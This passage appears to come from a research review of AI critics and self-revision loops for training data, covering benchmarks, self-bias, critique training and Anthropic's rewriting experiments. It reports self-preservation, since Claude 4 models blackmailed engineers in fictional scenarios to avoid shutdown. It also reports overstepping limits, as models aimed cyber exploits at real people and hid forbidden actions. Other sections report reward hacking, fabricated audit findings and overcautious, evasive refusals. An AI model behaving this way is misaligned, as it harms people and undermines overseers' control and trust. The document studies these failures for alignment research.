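| Chinese reading | 71.6% | 78.7% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Visual puzzles | 65.0% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 79.7% |
| Civil service | 69.7% | 84.4% | 84.9% | 85.9% |

Judging critiques gained 4 points over the vote in mathematics, 2.6 on visual puzzles and 1 or less elsewhere. Each test had only 64 questions, so one question equals about 1.6 points and most of these gains amount to one or two questions. People became more confident at the higher levels, and faster in most subjects. On the Chinese reading test, the average time fell from about 18 minutes to 10.

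The results were less regular when people judged the work of models that outperformed them. On hard mathematics questions, people alone scored 43.8%. They scored 68.8% after reading answers by a large Qwen model, 70.3% after also reading its critiques, and 65.6% after one more level of critique. On an advanced English test with the same model, the corresponding scores were 34.4%, 67.2%, 64.1% and 71.9%. Nearly all the improvement came from seeing the model's answers. A person who copied those answers would have scored 63.3% in mathematics and 65.6% in English, so judging them added a few points.

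Models did poorly as judges of critiques. Wen and colleagues had a mid-sized Qwen model critique pairs of its own answers. When both answers were right, the critique reached the right answer 98.4% of the time, and when both were wrong, 1.1% of the time. Adding a level of critique raised the second figure only to 1.6%. A smaller model from Google recovered from two wrong answers more often, 13.6% of the time, but it also abandoned the right answer in about a third of cases where both were right. These models were older and fairly small, and stronger ones would probably do better. The results still illustrate how false agreement can survive several rounds of checking when each round starts from the previous one.

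Adding a judge of critiques therefore mainly reduces false alarms. CriticGPT's human partners did this well. If no critique mentions an error, the judge has nothing to evaluate, and finding the error requires going back to the original example.

### Newer critics and naturally occurring errors

The CriticGPT tests used a 2024 model and short pieces of code, so their results are a poor guide to what a critic can find today. More recent tests use better models and harder material, and several use errors that arose naturally.

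For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected 200 attempted proofs of olympiad problems by three leading models of the time. Mathematicians spent more than 500 hours grading 1,860 steps and found 780 of them wrong. The researchers then tested 29 critics on the same steps. OpenAI's GPT-5 did best, with a balanced accuracy of 86.5%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of correct steps accepted and the share of wrong steps caught, so a critic that approves everything scores 50%.

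The weaker critics came close to doing that. Judging by its scores, GPT-4.1 accepted about 98% of the correct steps and caught only about 14% of the wrong ones. Good results on older tests did not guarantee good results here. One specialised critic from the Qwen family scored 78.3 on an earlier benchmark, where the mistakes came mostly from weaker models, but 37.3 on the same task with the new proofs.

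Pandit and colleagues also compared how well three models solved problems with how well they checked their own solutions. The models usually judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly, which the researchers took as a sign that checking is easier than solving. This is a low bar, because a critic that approved every step would score as well as the writer, being right about all the correct steps and wrong about the rest. A more useful result for developers is that extra reasoning improved the critics considerably, while a majority vote over many quick judgements by one model barely helped.

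OpenAI has since put a code reviewer into everyday use. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe it as a successor to CriticGPT, which they considered impractical to deploy. The new reviewer can search the whole codebase and run programs, which both helped it catch more serious bugs with fewer false alarms. The team accepted some missed bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because programmers stop reading reviews that are often wrong.

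The reviewer uses the same underlying model as Codex, which writes much of the code the reviewer checks. It commented on 36% of the changes that Codex had written entirely. Authors changed their code in response to 46% of these comments, compared with 53% of its comments on human-written changes. It found a smaller share of human-confirmed bugs in Codex's code than in human code. The writer and the critic may share blind spots, or the bugs in Codex's code may have been harder to find. Trębacz and colleagues nevertheless judged the reviewer similarly effective on both kinds of code. An author's edit is also weak evidence that a comment was right, because people sometimes make a harmless change to satisfy a reviewer.

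For checks used during training, the team instead tries to catch as many mistakes as possible, even if that means more false alarms. That is reasonable when the check only lowers a model's reward for one attempt. It is riskier in a rewriting pipeline, where a false alarm can lead to replacing a good example with a bad one.

The largest recent test, by Yang and colleagues, used 1,800 changes to real software, each containing a bug that people later confirmed and fixed. In the 1,000 changes from public projects, the best reviewer, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, identified the bug in one of its five most serious comments 71.9% of the time. A version running a Claude model from five months earlier scored 47.7%. Given that rate of improvement, the scores of the 2025 critics on olympiad proofs are probably out of date.

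The AI reviewer found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before the code change was merged, but only 64.2% of those that people noticed afterwards. It was therefore weaker on errors that people had initially missed, which are the kind left in a dataset after human review. Results fell by up to 25.5% on private code from a large company, where finding a bug more often required knowledge of the rest of the project. Some failures occurred because the AI reviewer relied on a misleading comment or description written by the code's author. Yang and colleagues counted only whether the known bug was among the AI reviewer's five comments, so their main figure does not measure how many of the other comments were false alarms.

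Detection rates were much lower in *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026), where eight models found only 15% to 31% of the issues that human reviewers had raised in 350 code changes. But Yang and colleagues argue that reviewers' comments include trivial complaints and omit valid ones, and a model that finds a real bug the reviewers missed gets no credit. The two studies also used different models and code, so the gap between 31% and 71.9% does not measure progress.

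### How far to trust results from planted errors

Many tests still use planted errors because they are easy to make and the correct answer is certain. In a typical example from *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), the researchers changed a "2.25× speed-up" in a paper's introduction to "2.5×" and left the correct figure in the results. A critic can find this error by comparing the two sections. If the original researchers had measured the speed-up wrongly, both sections would contain the same wrong number, and comparing them would not reveal the error.

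The difficulty of the planted errors can matter as much as the quality of the critic. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested whether models could find corrupted citations in legal documents. The models caught nearly all the easy ones. The hardest ones cited the right case but the wrong place in it, and models caught between 36.5% and 60.6% of these in one set of documents and between 51.5% and 82.7% in another. No model combined a high detection rate on the hardest errors with few false alarms, so newer models still show the trade-off that CriticGPT's developers described in 2024.

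McAleese and colleagues suggested that models could plant more realistic errors than people do. *FLAWS* (2025) uses a model to plant errors in scientific papers, then uses the same model to judge whether a critic has found them. This makes a large test practical, but limits it to errors that the model can generate and recognise.

Planted errors can also influence what a critic invents. In *When Auditors Fabricate*, Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues (2026) inserted typing errors, reversed statements and absurd phrases into academic papers and asked Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro to find them. The model reported some absurdities that were in none of the papers, including a "telepathic squirrel", and their style was much the same as that of the planted ones. Parekh and colleagues recommend checking with a program that every reported passage exists in the source. This would catch invented quotations but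 not false objections to real sentences.

A developer can plant errors in a dataset to estimate how many natural ones a critic has missed. Suppose the critic finds 80 of 100 planted errors and 400 natural ones. If both kinds are equally easy to find, the data originally contained about 500 natural errors and 100 remain. But if the critic catches only half of the natural errors, 400 remain. The estimate is too low whenever planted errors are easier to find than natural ones, and the developer can discover this only by having people carefully check a sample of the examples the critic accepted.

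## Experiments on models that revise their own work

Many systems repeat the cycle of critique and revision so that the critic has more than one chance to find an error. Often the same model writes, critiques and revises the text. Experiments on these loops track a text from round to round and compare the model's own score with a measure from outside the loop.

### How a model's score drifts away from quality

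Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, ran up to ten rounds with six models, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini. In each round, the model listed the faults in its latest text and wrote a revision, which replaced the old version only if the model scored it higher. Xu and colleagues defined self-bias as the average amount by which a model overrates its own text:

self-bias = average of (model's score − true score)

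An average can hide a lopsided pattern. A model that overrates one text by 20 points and underrates four others by 5 has an average of zero. The researchers therefore added a second statistic, distance skewness, which compares every pair of differences *x*ᵢ and *x*ⱼ between the model's score and the true one:

skewness = 1 − (sum of |*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ|) / (sum of |*x*ᵢ + *x*ⱼ|)

If one text is overrated by 5 and another is underrated by 5, the skewness is 0 because the errors balance. If both are overrated by 5, the skewness is 1.

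The main task was translation into English from Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo, with 100 passages from each. A perfect translation scored 0, and a translation lost one point for each minor error and five for each major one, down to a minimum of −25. The researchers used BLEURT, a program that compares a translation with a human one, as a substitute for human scores. The models also had to write texts using about 30 given words and solve mathematics problems.

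Self-bias grew over the rounds in all three tasks. In translation, GPT-4 and Gemini scored their own work higher and higher, while the BLEURT scores did not improve. A graduate student marked 50 Yoruba translations from before the first revision and 50 from after the tenth, and also found no measurable improvement. By the student's marks, GPT-4 overrated its work by 8.1 points at the start and 14.6 at the end, and Gemini by 9.6 and 17.6.

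One Yoruba sentence was about mice that used to be diabetic and no longer were. GPT-4 first translated this as "four rats without diabetes that have developed diabetes", and both GPT-4 and the human rater scored the translation −11. After two revisions, GPT-4 had changed "without diabetes" to "non-diabetic" and "he added" to "he elaborated", but the translation still mistook the mice for rats and had them developing diabetes. The human rater scored it −11 again, while GPT-4 gave it a perfect score.

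The revisions did make the translations more fluent and easier to understand, according to UniEval, a separate scoring model. In training data, this fluency can also be a drawback, since a smooth mistranslation is probably harder for a reviewer to notice than a clumsy one. On the word-inclusion task, the share of GPT-3.5's texts that used every required word rose from about 2% to 20% by the fifth round and then levelled off. The model's own estimate of its quality had risen much faster.

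Some of the growing gap would appear even without favouritism, because the loop keeps only revisions with higher scores. Suppose 11 versions of a text are equally good, and a fair judge's scores scatter around the true value with a standard deviation of 4 points (an invented figure). The highest-scoring version will be overrated by about 6 points on average. This can also happen without any revision. When Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, chose the best of 32 of its own translations, it overrated its choice by 20.9 points, compared with 8.8 for a single translation. If a developer selects training examples by a model's top scores, those scores are therefore likely to be too high.

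Another experiment suggests that models also favor familiar wording. Xu and colleagues took 100 translations from a different system, all of which GPT-4 and Gemini had underrated, and had the two models paraphrase them. The paraphrases were mostly worse than the originals, but the models scored them as improvements.

### Do newer models still prefer their own text?

A cleaner test of favouritism has different judges rate the same text. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) had eight recent models answer 620 questions from practising physicians. Each model then scored all eight answers out of 5 and ranked them, without knowing which model had written which. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges did. All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the others did, but not all of them gave their own answers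 higher scores.

| Judge | Places above the other judges' ranking | Score compared with the other judges' |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.94 | +0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.22 | −0.75 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.97 | +0.02 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.32 | 0.00 |

GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers lower than the other judges did, yet ranked them above 94% of the competing answers. Both results are possible because a strict judge can give every answer a low score and still put its own first. So the inflated self-scores that Xu and colleagues found in every model they tested are no longer universal, but preference for one's own text still appears in rankings. A strict judge with a fixed pass mark may discard good examples of its own, but it will tend to choose its own revision over another model's.

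Hiding the names of the models that wrote the answers does not stop judges from preferring their own. When Ansari and colleagues revealed the names, the preference shrank slightly, by 0.09 places. The judges were presumably responding to style, or applying the same standards they had used when writing. Physicians had not finished reviewing the answers, so the judges' rankings of their own answers could be compared only with other models' rankings, and a judge that ranked itself higher than the others did may sometimes have been right.

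A year earlier, *RefusalBench* (2025) had found differences in how models judged their own output. Claude 4 Sonnet approved 88% of its own output, while other models approved 97% of it. Amazon's Nova Pro approved all of its own output, while other models approved 84% of it.

Precise criteria do not remove models' preference for their own work either. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked judges yes-or-no questions that a program could also answer, such as whether a piece of code would pass a given test. When the code would fail, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to say it would pass if GPT-5 had written it as if an unrelated model had. These mistakes were rare, as 97% of its verdicts were right. They may not show favouritism, because a model that misunderstands a problem will write the wrong code and then misjudge the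 test for the same reason. On simpler questions about following instructions, 11 of 12 judges tended to favour their own output, but the effect was statistically clear for only two. Using a panel of judges from five model families reduced the preference but did not eliminate it.

### Correcting mistakes with and without outside information

Early results on self-correction seemed to conflict. *Self-Refine* (2023) reported that models improved their work by criticising and revising it, and that when a revision didn't help, it was usually because the critique was wrong. Later that year, Huang and colleagues found in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that models reviewing their own answers to problems such as school arithmetic often failed to improve without good outside feedback, and could get worse.

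The two findings are compatible. Rereading helps when a mistake is easier to spot than to avoid, such as a word missing from a list. It helps much less when the model lacks the necessary knowledge. For example, if a model has not learned what a Yoruba word means, rereading its translation will not supply the meaning.

To supply the missing information, Xu and colleagues replaced the model's critiques with those of a program that could see the human translation. The program reported the location, type and severity of each error but left the correction to the model. With this feedback, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini all improved over five rounds. The human mark for the sentence about the mice rose from −11 to −1 in two revisions. This is evidence that accurate feedback helps, but it isn't a practical method, because a developer who already had human translations would hardly need the loop.

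*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025), the largest test since then, covered 34 models and 1,000 problems in subjects from law to mathematics. It gave each problem a checklist of about ten requirements and counted an answer as right only if it met all of them. The models had up to five attempts, under three conditions.

| Model and condition | First attempt | Fifth attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no feedback | 29.5% | 31.3% |
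| Gemini 2.5 Pro, given the whole checklist | 29.5% | 75.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, told which items it had failed | 29.5% | 94.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, no feedback | 18.7% | 20.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, told which items it had failed | 18.7% | 98.4% |

The highest figures overstate the models' ability to revise, because the feedback came from the same checklist used to score the answers. The models could usually make a change once told it was needed, but they seldom identified the needed changes on their own. When Lee and colleagues gave feedback on half the items, the models fixed those and made little progress on the rest.

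Newer models have done a little better. Most of the ordinary models in the test got slightly worse over five unaided attempts, while the best commercial reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, gained up to 2.6 points. Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points on law. But DeepSeek-R1, also a reasoning model, wrote about 70% less reasoning after its first attempt, and between its second and third attempts it spoiled correct work more than twice as often as it repaired faulty work. The test's strongest models date from 2025, and their successors may do better.

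A bad draft can also lead a model to repeat the same mistake in its next attempt. In *Contextual Drag* (2026), GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller reasoning model from OpenAI, repeatedly revised its own solutions. Its accuracy fell from round to round, whereas a majority vote among fresh solutions became steadily more accurate. This was one of the most badly affected models, but the result suggests a simple comparison for any developer who can run several passes. They could use the same amount of compute to generate new drafts without showing the model the old one, then compare the results with those from revision.

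In *FinLFQA* (2025), a test of long answers to financial questions, every model got worse when it relied on its own feedback. Critiques from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model helped a 3-billion-parameter model, but a 1-billion-parameter model could not use them. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that two weaker models corrected their own mistakes 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger one. The paper suggests that a strong model's remaining errors lie deeper in its reasoning. If so, self-review is least likely to fix the errors left in data written by a strong model.

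A model's decision to stop revising is also weak evidence that the text is finished. The models in *RefineBench* typically stopped after three or four rounds, when most of their answers still failed the checklist. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (Stroganov, 2026), six models repeatedly rewrote their own standing instructions and decided when to stop. Two Claude models declared themselves finished in every run, while GPT-4o did so in 11%. Stopping depended more on the model than on the goal it had been given.

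### SCRIT: keeping critiques that lead to an accepted correction

Since a critic's opinion of its own work is unreliable, several groups instead judge a critique by what happens when a model acts on it. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models*, used this idea to train a mathematics critic on its own critiques. They call the method SCRIT, and it has four steps:

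1. Seven models solve a large set of problems, and the researchers sort the solutions into right and wrong by comparing the final answers with reference answers.
2. The critic, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, reads a solution from the "right" group. It then goes through a different solution step by step, stops at the first error and writes a correction.
3. The same model checks the correction without seeing the reference. The system keeps the critique only if the model finds no error.
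4. The model trains on the surviving critiques, again without the references, so that it learns to criticise solutions unaided.

The second step includes a reference solution to keep the model from approving whatever it is given. When Tang and colleagues trained on critiques written without references, the critic improved less and soon stopped improving. They got the worst results when they had a model plant the errors, because those errors were simple and repetitive, unlike the subtle bugs people planted for CriticGPT.

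After training, the critic corrected 50.0% of deliberately wrong solutions, up from 39.7%. When it reviewed solutions by the original Qwen model, the share that ended up right rose only from 61.7% to 62.9%, and most of that gain came from one of the eight tests. The improvement was smallest on the kinds of mistakes the model itself makes, which matter most for self-revision.

SCRIT can still reward a wrong correction. The check in its third step relies on the verdict of the model that wrote the correction and does not compare the correction with the reference answer, so a mistake that the model makes both times will pass. The reference answers also came from a model, and a human check of 100 found about 85% of them right. Where the reference is wrong, the critic may learn to object to a correct solution. SCRIT's check passed 92% of critiques on school arithmetic but only 27% on olympiad problems,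 so the training data lean towards problems the model already handled well. Removing this check lowered the accuracy of the corrections by just 0.8 points, but it hurt the critic's ability to locate errors more.

### Rewarding critiques for the revisions they produce

*Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (Yu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) used no reference answers, so it could include tasks such as conversation and summarising. The critic wrote four critiques of each answer, and the model that had written the answer produced five revisions from each critique. A large Qwen model then compared each revision with the original answer twice, with the order reversed the second time. A revision scored 1 if Qwen rated it better than the original, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if Qwen rated it worse. A critique's reward was the average of its revisions' scores, and training made the critic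 more likely to write critiques that earned high rewards.

GPT-4 preferred revisions guided by a small Llama 3 critic to the original answers 75.8% of the time before the critic was trained and 84.3% of the time afterward. GPT-4 is another model judge, so questions with known answers provide more convincing evidence. On school arithmetic, 42.1% of the original answers were right. Revision without a critique raised this to 54.4%, revision with the untrained critic's critiques to 58.1%, and revision with the trained critic's critiques to 71.0%. On two programming tests, the trained critic's advantage over the untrained one was much smaller, at 1.8 and 2.6 points.

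Yu and colleagues also asked people to compare critiques and, separately, the revisions that followed. People preferred the trained critic's critiques to those of a much larger Llama model by 50.5 percentage points (wins minus losses), and to those of a critic trained on a model's preferences between critiques by 8.5 points. They preferred the revisions that followed its critiques by about 20 points in both comparisons. How much people liked a critique was a poor predictor of how much it would help, which is a reason to be careful with critics trained on human rankings of critiques, such as CriticGPT.

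The obvious weakness is that a critic is rewarded whenever the judge prefers the revision, even if the revision is no more accurate. Judges have known preferences that a critic could learn to satisfy. In the study by Ansari and colleagues, doubling the length of an answer was associated with a rise of 1.3 places in the ranking. The scoring rule also discourages leaving good work alone. If an answer is already correct, a critic that says so would probably get a tie and a reward of 0.5, while one that prompts a more polished version may get 1. In a mostly correct dataset, this would encourage needless rewriting. Detecting the problem requires scoring the revisions independently of the judge, as people did for the essay-editing loop in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024).

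### Weak critics of strong models

The methods so far use a critic about as capable as the writer, or a more capable judge. For the strongest models, a more capable judge may not exist. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a weaker model as the critic. The critic only has to suggest a useful direction for the stronger model to follow, such as checking a boundary case or a forgotten condition. It need not solve the problem or decide whether the answer is right.

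In one test, a small Qwen model acted as critic for a larger one on 60 competition mathematics problems. On its own, the small model solved 40% of them and the larger one solved 71.7%. With the small model's critiques, the larger model solved 75.0%, a gain of only two problems. On a test of following instructions, critiques from a small Microsoft model, Phi-4-mini, raised the score of the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 from 61.6% to 72.1%.

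It is less clear that the content of the critiques produced the second gain. Jin and colleagues also reused critiques chosen because they had turned a right answer into a wrong one. Given 16 attempts, Phi-4 met the instructions at least once on 77.8% of tasks without critiques, 90.8% with ordinary ones and 88.0% with the harmful ones. Most of the benefit seems to have come from a second try at the answer, but Jin and colleagues did not test revision without a critique, which would settle the question. The content of the critique appears to have mattered more on difficult science questions, where harmful critiques left the model's performance about where it started.

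To make the improvement permanent, the researchers used the strong model as its own teacher. The strong model answers a question, the weak model criticises the answer, and the strong model revises it. The system keeps the critique if the revision is correct and the critique looks relevant and useful. The strong model then processes its original answer twice, once with the critique and once without. Training moves the probabilities it assigns without the critique towards those it assigns with the critique, so that it learns to behave as if it had already been given the critique. The cycle then repeats with new answers.

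Average accuracy on the instruction test rose from 61.6% to 68.7% and was still there at the last measurement. Accuracy on science questions rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7% but fell to 39.3% by the end of training, losing about three-quarters of the gain.

The filter can keep a bad critique in two ways. If the original answer was already right, an empty or mistaken comment passes the first test as long as the strong model ignores it, so only the judgement of relevance can reject it. A wrong objection can also survive if it makes the model reconsider and find the right answer for other reasons. A more serious problem is that the filter depends on knowing whether the revision is correct. Jin and colleagues used questions with known answers, but they designed the method for work that the supervisor cannot judge. For that work, another model would have to decide which revisions are correct,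 and it would approve the errors it shares with the writer.

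## Fine-tuning experiments on revised answers

A revised answer can score higher with a judge, or come closer to a reference answer, without being better training data. To check whether it is better, researchers fine-tune the same model on original, filtered and revised versions of a dataset and then test the resulting models. Few experiments include all three versions. The two most relevant Anthropic experiments concern how a model behaves, and neither measured whether the revised answers were true.

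### The loop in Constitutional AI

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, wanted to train a harmless assistant without asking people to label harmful answers. They wrote 16 short principles, which they called a constitution, and started from a model whose earlier training had rewarded only helpfulness. The model answered a prompt designed to draw out harmful content, criticised its answer against one of the principles, and rewrote the answer to remove the faults. In one example, a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi and the model recommends an app. The model then criticises this answer as an invasion of the neighbour's privacy and possibly illegal, and rewrites it to advise against getting into the wifi.

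The model went through this cycle four times for each of 182,831 prompts, with a principle drawn at random each time, which produced about 730,000 revised answers. The researchers fine-tuned a pretrained model on all of them, along with about 270,000 ordinary answers from the helpful-only model to keep the new model useful. Crowdworkers who compared the models in conversation judged the new model less harmful than the helpful-only model, but more harmful than a model trained on human judgements of harm. It became less harmful than that model only after a further stage of reinforcement learning, which used a preference model whose training data on harm came from a model's comparisons of answers.

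Bai and colleagues also scored the revisions themselves, using preference models trained on human comparisons. Harmlessness scores rose with every revision while helpfulness scores fell, which a developer who tracked only harmlessness would not have noticed. Some of that fall is intended, since refusing to explain how to shoplift is less helpful to the person who asked.

Too much reinforcement learning exaggerated some of the student models' tendencies. They became too harsh towards people who sent harmful prompts, or ended most of these answers with stock reassurances that the user was valued and cared for. Human labels had caused a similar problem in Anthropic's previous project, where crowdworkers rewarded evasive answers and the resulting assistant often refused to answer controversial questions. In both cases, the labels consistently favoured one kind of answer, and training made the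 models give it habitually.

### What the written critique adds

Bai and colleagues also had models of several sizes revise their answers directly, without writing a critique. Critiques led to less harmful revisions from the small models but made no noticeable difference for the large ones. The researchers read critiques by a 52-billion-parameter model and found that they were often inaccurate or overstated. The revisions were still generally less harmful than the first answers.

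In a published example, a user asks how to steal from a grocery store, and the first answer gives practical tips. The first revision advises against theft and mentions food banks. A later critique is that the answer should point out that theft is illegal, which it already did. The last critique is that discussing the law may be too intense for young children, although the question doesn't involve children. The final revision then omits the statement that theft is illegal. Every revision was far better than the original tips, even though the critiques contradicted each other.

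Much of the improvement probably came from the instruction to remove harmful, unethical and illegal content. A model that could already recognise such content had little need for a separate list. The first answers were also so bad that making them more cautious in almost any way improved them. School arithmetic is different because the reviser has to find the wrong step, and there the critic trained by Yu, Xiang and colleagues helped far more than revision alone. A critique seems to help most when it contains something the reviser would not have found by rereading.

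Bai and colleagues kept the critiques because they might make the model's reasoning easier to inspect. This was reasonable, but an inaccurate critique is a poor record of why an answer changed. They also compared only the harmlessness scores of the revisions. They did not train one student on revisions made with critiques and another on revisions made without them, so it is unknown whether the critiques affected the student.

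### Why filtering out bad behaviour was not enough

Anthropic later used rewriting to correct a specific fault in its Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested several remedies on three kinds of scenario, each offering the model a different unethical way to reach its goal: blackmail, sabotaging research, or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of these tests.

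The researchers tried the obvious remedy of training on good behaviour in situations similar to the tests. Claude generated the scenarios, and a model judge removed every transcript in which the assistant acted unethically. Training on the roughly 10,000 remaining transcripts lowered the misbehaviour rate only to 15%. Filtering by Anthropic's preference model score worked even less well. The researchers thought this was probably because that model was poor at judging proper conduct in such situations.

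Every transcript in the filtered set showed the right choice, but many simply passed up the chance to misbehave. The researchers then generated new responses using an added instruction to oppose deception and leave final decisions to people, among other things. They deleted the instruction before training. The new responses tended to discuss the ethical problem openly, and misbehaviour fell to about 3% after training on them. The same filter had processed both datasets, so the assistant made the acceptable choice in both. The datasets differed in what else the assistant wrote, which a filter that checks only the choice cannot detect.

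### The six-step pipeline for advice

Training on near copies of a test can suppress a fault there without curing it elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues therefore built another dataset, in which the *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. They made it in six steps:

1. They divided Anthropic's constitution, by now a long description of how Claude should think and behave, into sections.
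2. They generated scenarios in which a user needs help with a difficult problem, such as arbitrating a copyright dispute about AI-generated work.
3. Claude Sonnet 4 drafted the user's prompt.
4. Claude reviewed the prompt and improved it, for instance by cutting background that a real user would not give.
5. Claude answered the prompt under an added instruction to follow the constitution.
6. A new instance of Claude read the whole conversation alongside the relevant section of the constitution, and rewrote the answer to fit that section as closely as possible.

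The researchers then left out individual steps and trained a new student each time.

| Training data | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None (Claude Sonnet 4 as it was) | – | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, filtered | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, added instruction, filtered | 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more data | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice, all six steps | 3 million | about 1% |
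| Advice, prompts not improved | – | 2% |
| Advice, answers not rewritten | – | 19% |

The post's introduction gives the result of the full pipeline as zero, but it also describes the final rewrite as a 19-fold reduction from 19%, or about 1%. Improving the prompts made no clear difference, since 2% was within the margin of error. Almost all the benefit disappeared without the final rewrite. The advice data did as well as the largest set of test-like scenarios, despite containing only about 1/28 as much text.

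The 19% and the 1% are a fair comparison, because the two students trained on the same kind of advice, one without the final rewriting step and one with it. This is good evidence that rewriting helped. The evidence that rewriting beats filtering is weaker, because the 15% for filtering comes from a dataset with different situations, and the researchers do not report a filtered version of the unrewritten advice.

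### Why the final rewrite may have worked

The final step combined a review of the answer, a section of the constitution, and a new draft. Kutasov and colleagues believe the important part is the explanation in the finished answer, which teaches the student *why* one action is better. Their test-like scenarios support this, since adding ethical discussion to answers that already made the right choice cut misbehaviour from 15% to 3%. But the instruction that produced those discussions also named values, such as openness and deference to human decisions, so the student may have learned the values themselves, whether or not the explanations helped.

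Access to the constitution cannot explain the whole gain. According to the post's appendix, the instruction used for the first answers already included a part of the constitution about safety, and the student trained on those answers still misbehaved in 19% of tests. However, the reviewer saw a section chosen for the specific scenario, so a better-matched passage could explain some of the gain.

The critique's contribution is harder to judge. Kutasov and colleagues did not publish the review prompt for the advice, but they did publish the one for a related pipeline that produces documents about the constitution. That prompt tells Claude to list the problems it has found and then write an improved version. It also lets Claude copy the document unchanged if nothing needs fixing, which is a sensible protection against needless rewriting. The researchers did not compare this method with direct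 rewriting, so it is unknown whether listing the problems improved the documents.

Separating these causes would require training a few more student models. One could train on answers that Claude rewrote with the constitution but without reviewing them first, and another on answers that it reviewed without the constitution. A third could train on answers written from scratch with the relevant section in view, which would show whether having a draft to improve helped.

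Claude Sonnet 4 wrote and rewrote the advice that nearly eliminated the misbehaviour, even though it had itself misbehaved in more than a fifth of the tests. The model had probably learned that blackmail was wrong and could explain this to a user, but did not reliably act on it when it was the one under threat. Rewriting could therefore draw on knowledge the model already had, but a model that has learned a false statement as true lacks the knowledge needed to correct it. Kutasov and colleagues attribute the misbehaviour to safety training that had consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations. They think that in unfamiliar situations the model fell back on the way AI characters behave in the text it had learned from. Consistent with this, it misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

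### Errors that the behaviour tests would miss

The tests measure blackmail, sabotage and framing, so they would not detect a false claim about copyright law or network security in the rewritten advice. Kutasov and colleagues report no check of such claims. In their published example, a security architect at a power grid asks how much of the network automated defences should be allowed to affect without human approval. Claude declines to name a figure and suggests letting the system act alone only where the effects are small and easy to reverse. It also says that a well-known pipeline attack involved a different method and a different kind of failure. Advice like this could contain a technical mistake, and a student that learned it would still score well on the blackmail tests.

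The document prompt warns the reviewer that factual inaccuracies could teach a model to make things up, and tells it to be especially critical of detailed claims about the outside world. A later step scores each document for consistency with the constitution. Removing claims that nobody can check is an easy way to reduce hidden errors, but it works only when the outside facts are unimportant, and a dataset meant to teach medicine or engineering needs them.

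Some possible faults are matters of judgement. In the power-grid example, Claude says that the people responsible for the grid should set the limit. That may be wise, or it may be unhelpful to an expert who asked for a recommendation. If the reviewer consistently prefers one kind of response, rewriting will spread that preference through the dataset. Self-bias would make it hard for the same model to notice this, so people would have to rate the advice for accuracy and usefulness before and after rewriting.

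### Does better behaviour carry over to other situations?

Kutasov and colleagues also ran a broader automated audit, using models to look for many kinds of misconduct. The student trained on advice had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour. Training on test-like scenarios had not produced a comparable improvement on such audits, although both kinds of training reduced blackmail in the tests to nearly zero. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on test-like scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved much more often than later models that were not trained on such scenarios. This is good evidence that the gains from advice did not come only from practising for the test. An automated audit can still miss misconduct that neither the auditor nor the rewriter recognises.

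Training on invented documents also helped. In one experiment, training Claude on documents about its constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In separate runs on a smaller Claude model, the improvements from constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. OpenAI had less success with a related approach. For *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, its researchers trained a model on documents about aligned or misaligned AI before the final training stages. The model scored about the same on realistic conversations and tasks with either kind of document. The two companies used different documents, models and tests, so OpenAI's result doesn't directly refute Anthropic's, but it is a reason not to assume that Anthropic's result will hold for every model.

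In Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. By then, Claude and other AI systems had aimed cyber exploits at real people and systems, and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Anthropic had used the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* in every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. These methods may have prevented worse behaviour, but near-perfect results on fictional dilemmas did not mean that the models would behave well in real computer systems.

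### Dropping examples compared with replacing them

Google DeepMind researchers have found separate evidence that filtering can fail to remove a trait. They first traced most of the safety-relevant properties of the company's Gemini models to pretraining and fine-tuning on example answers, not to reinforcement learning. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) reports that even when the examples cause a bad trait, deleting the ones that show it often works surprisingly poorly.

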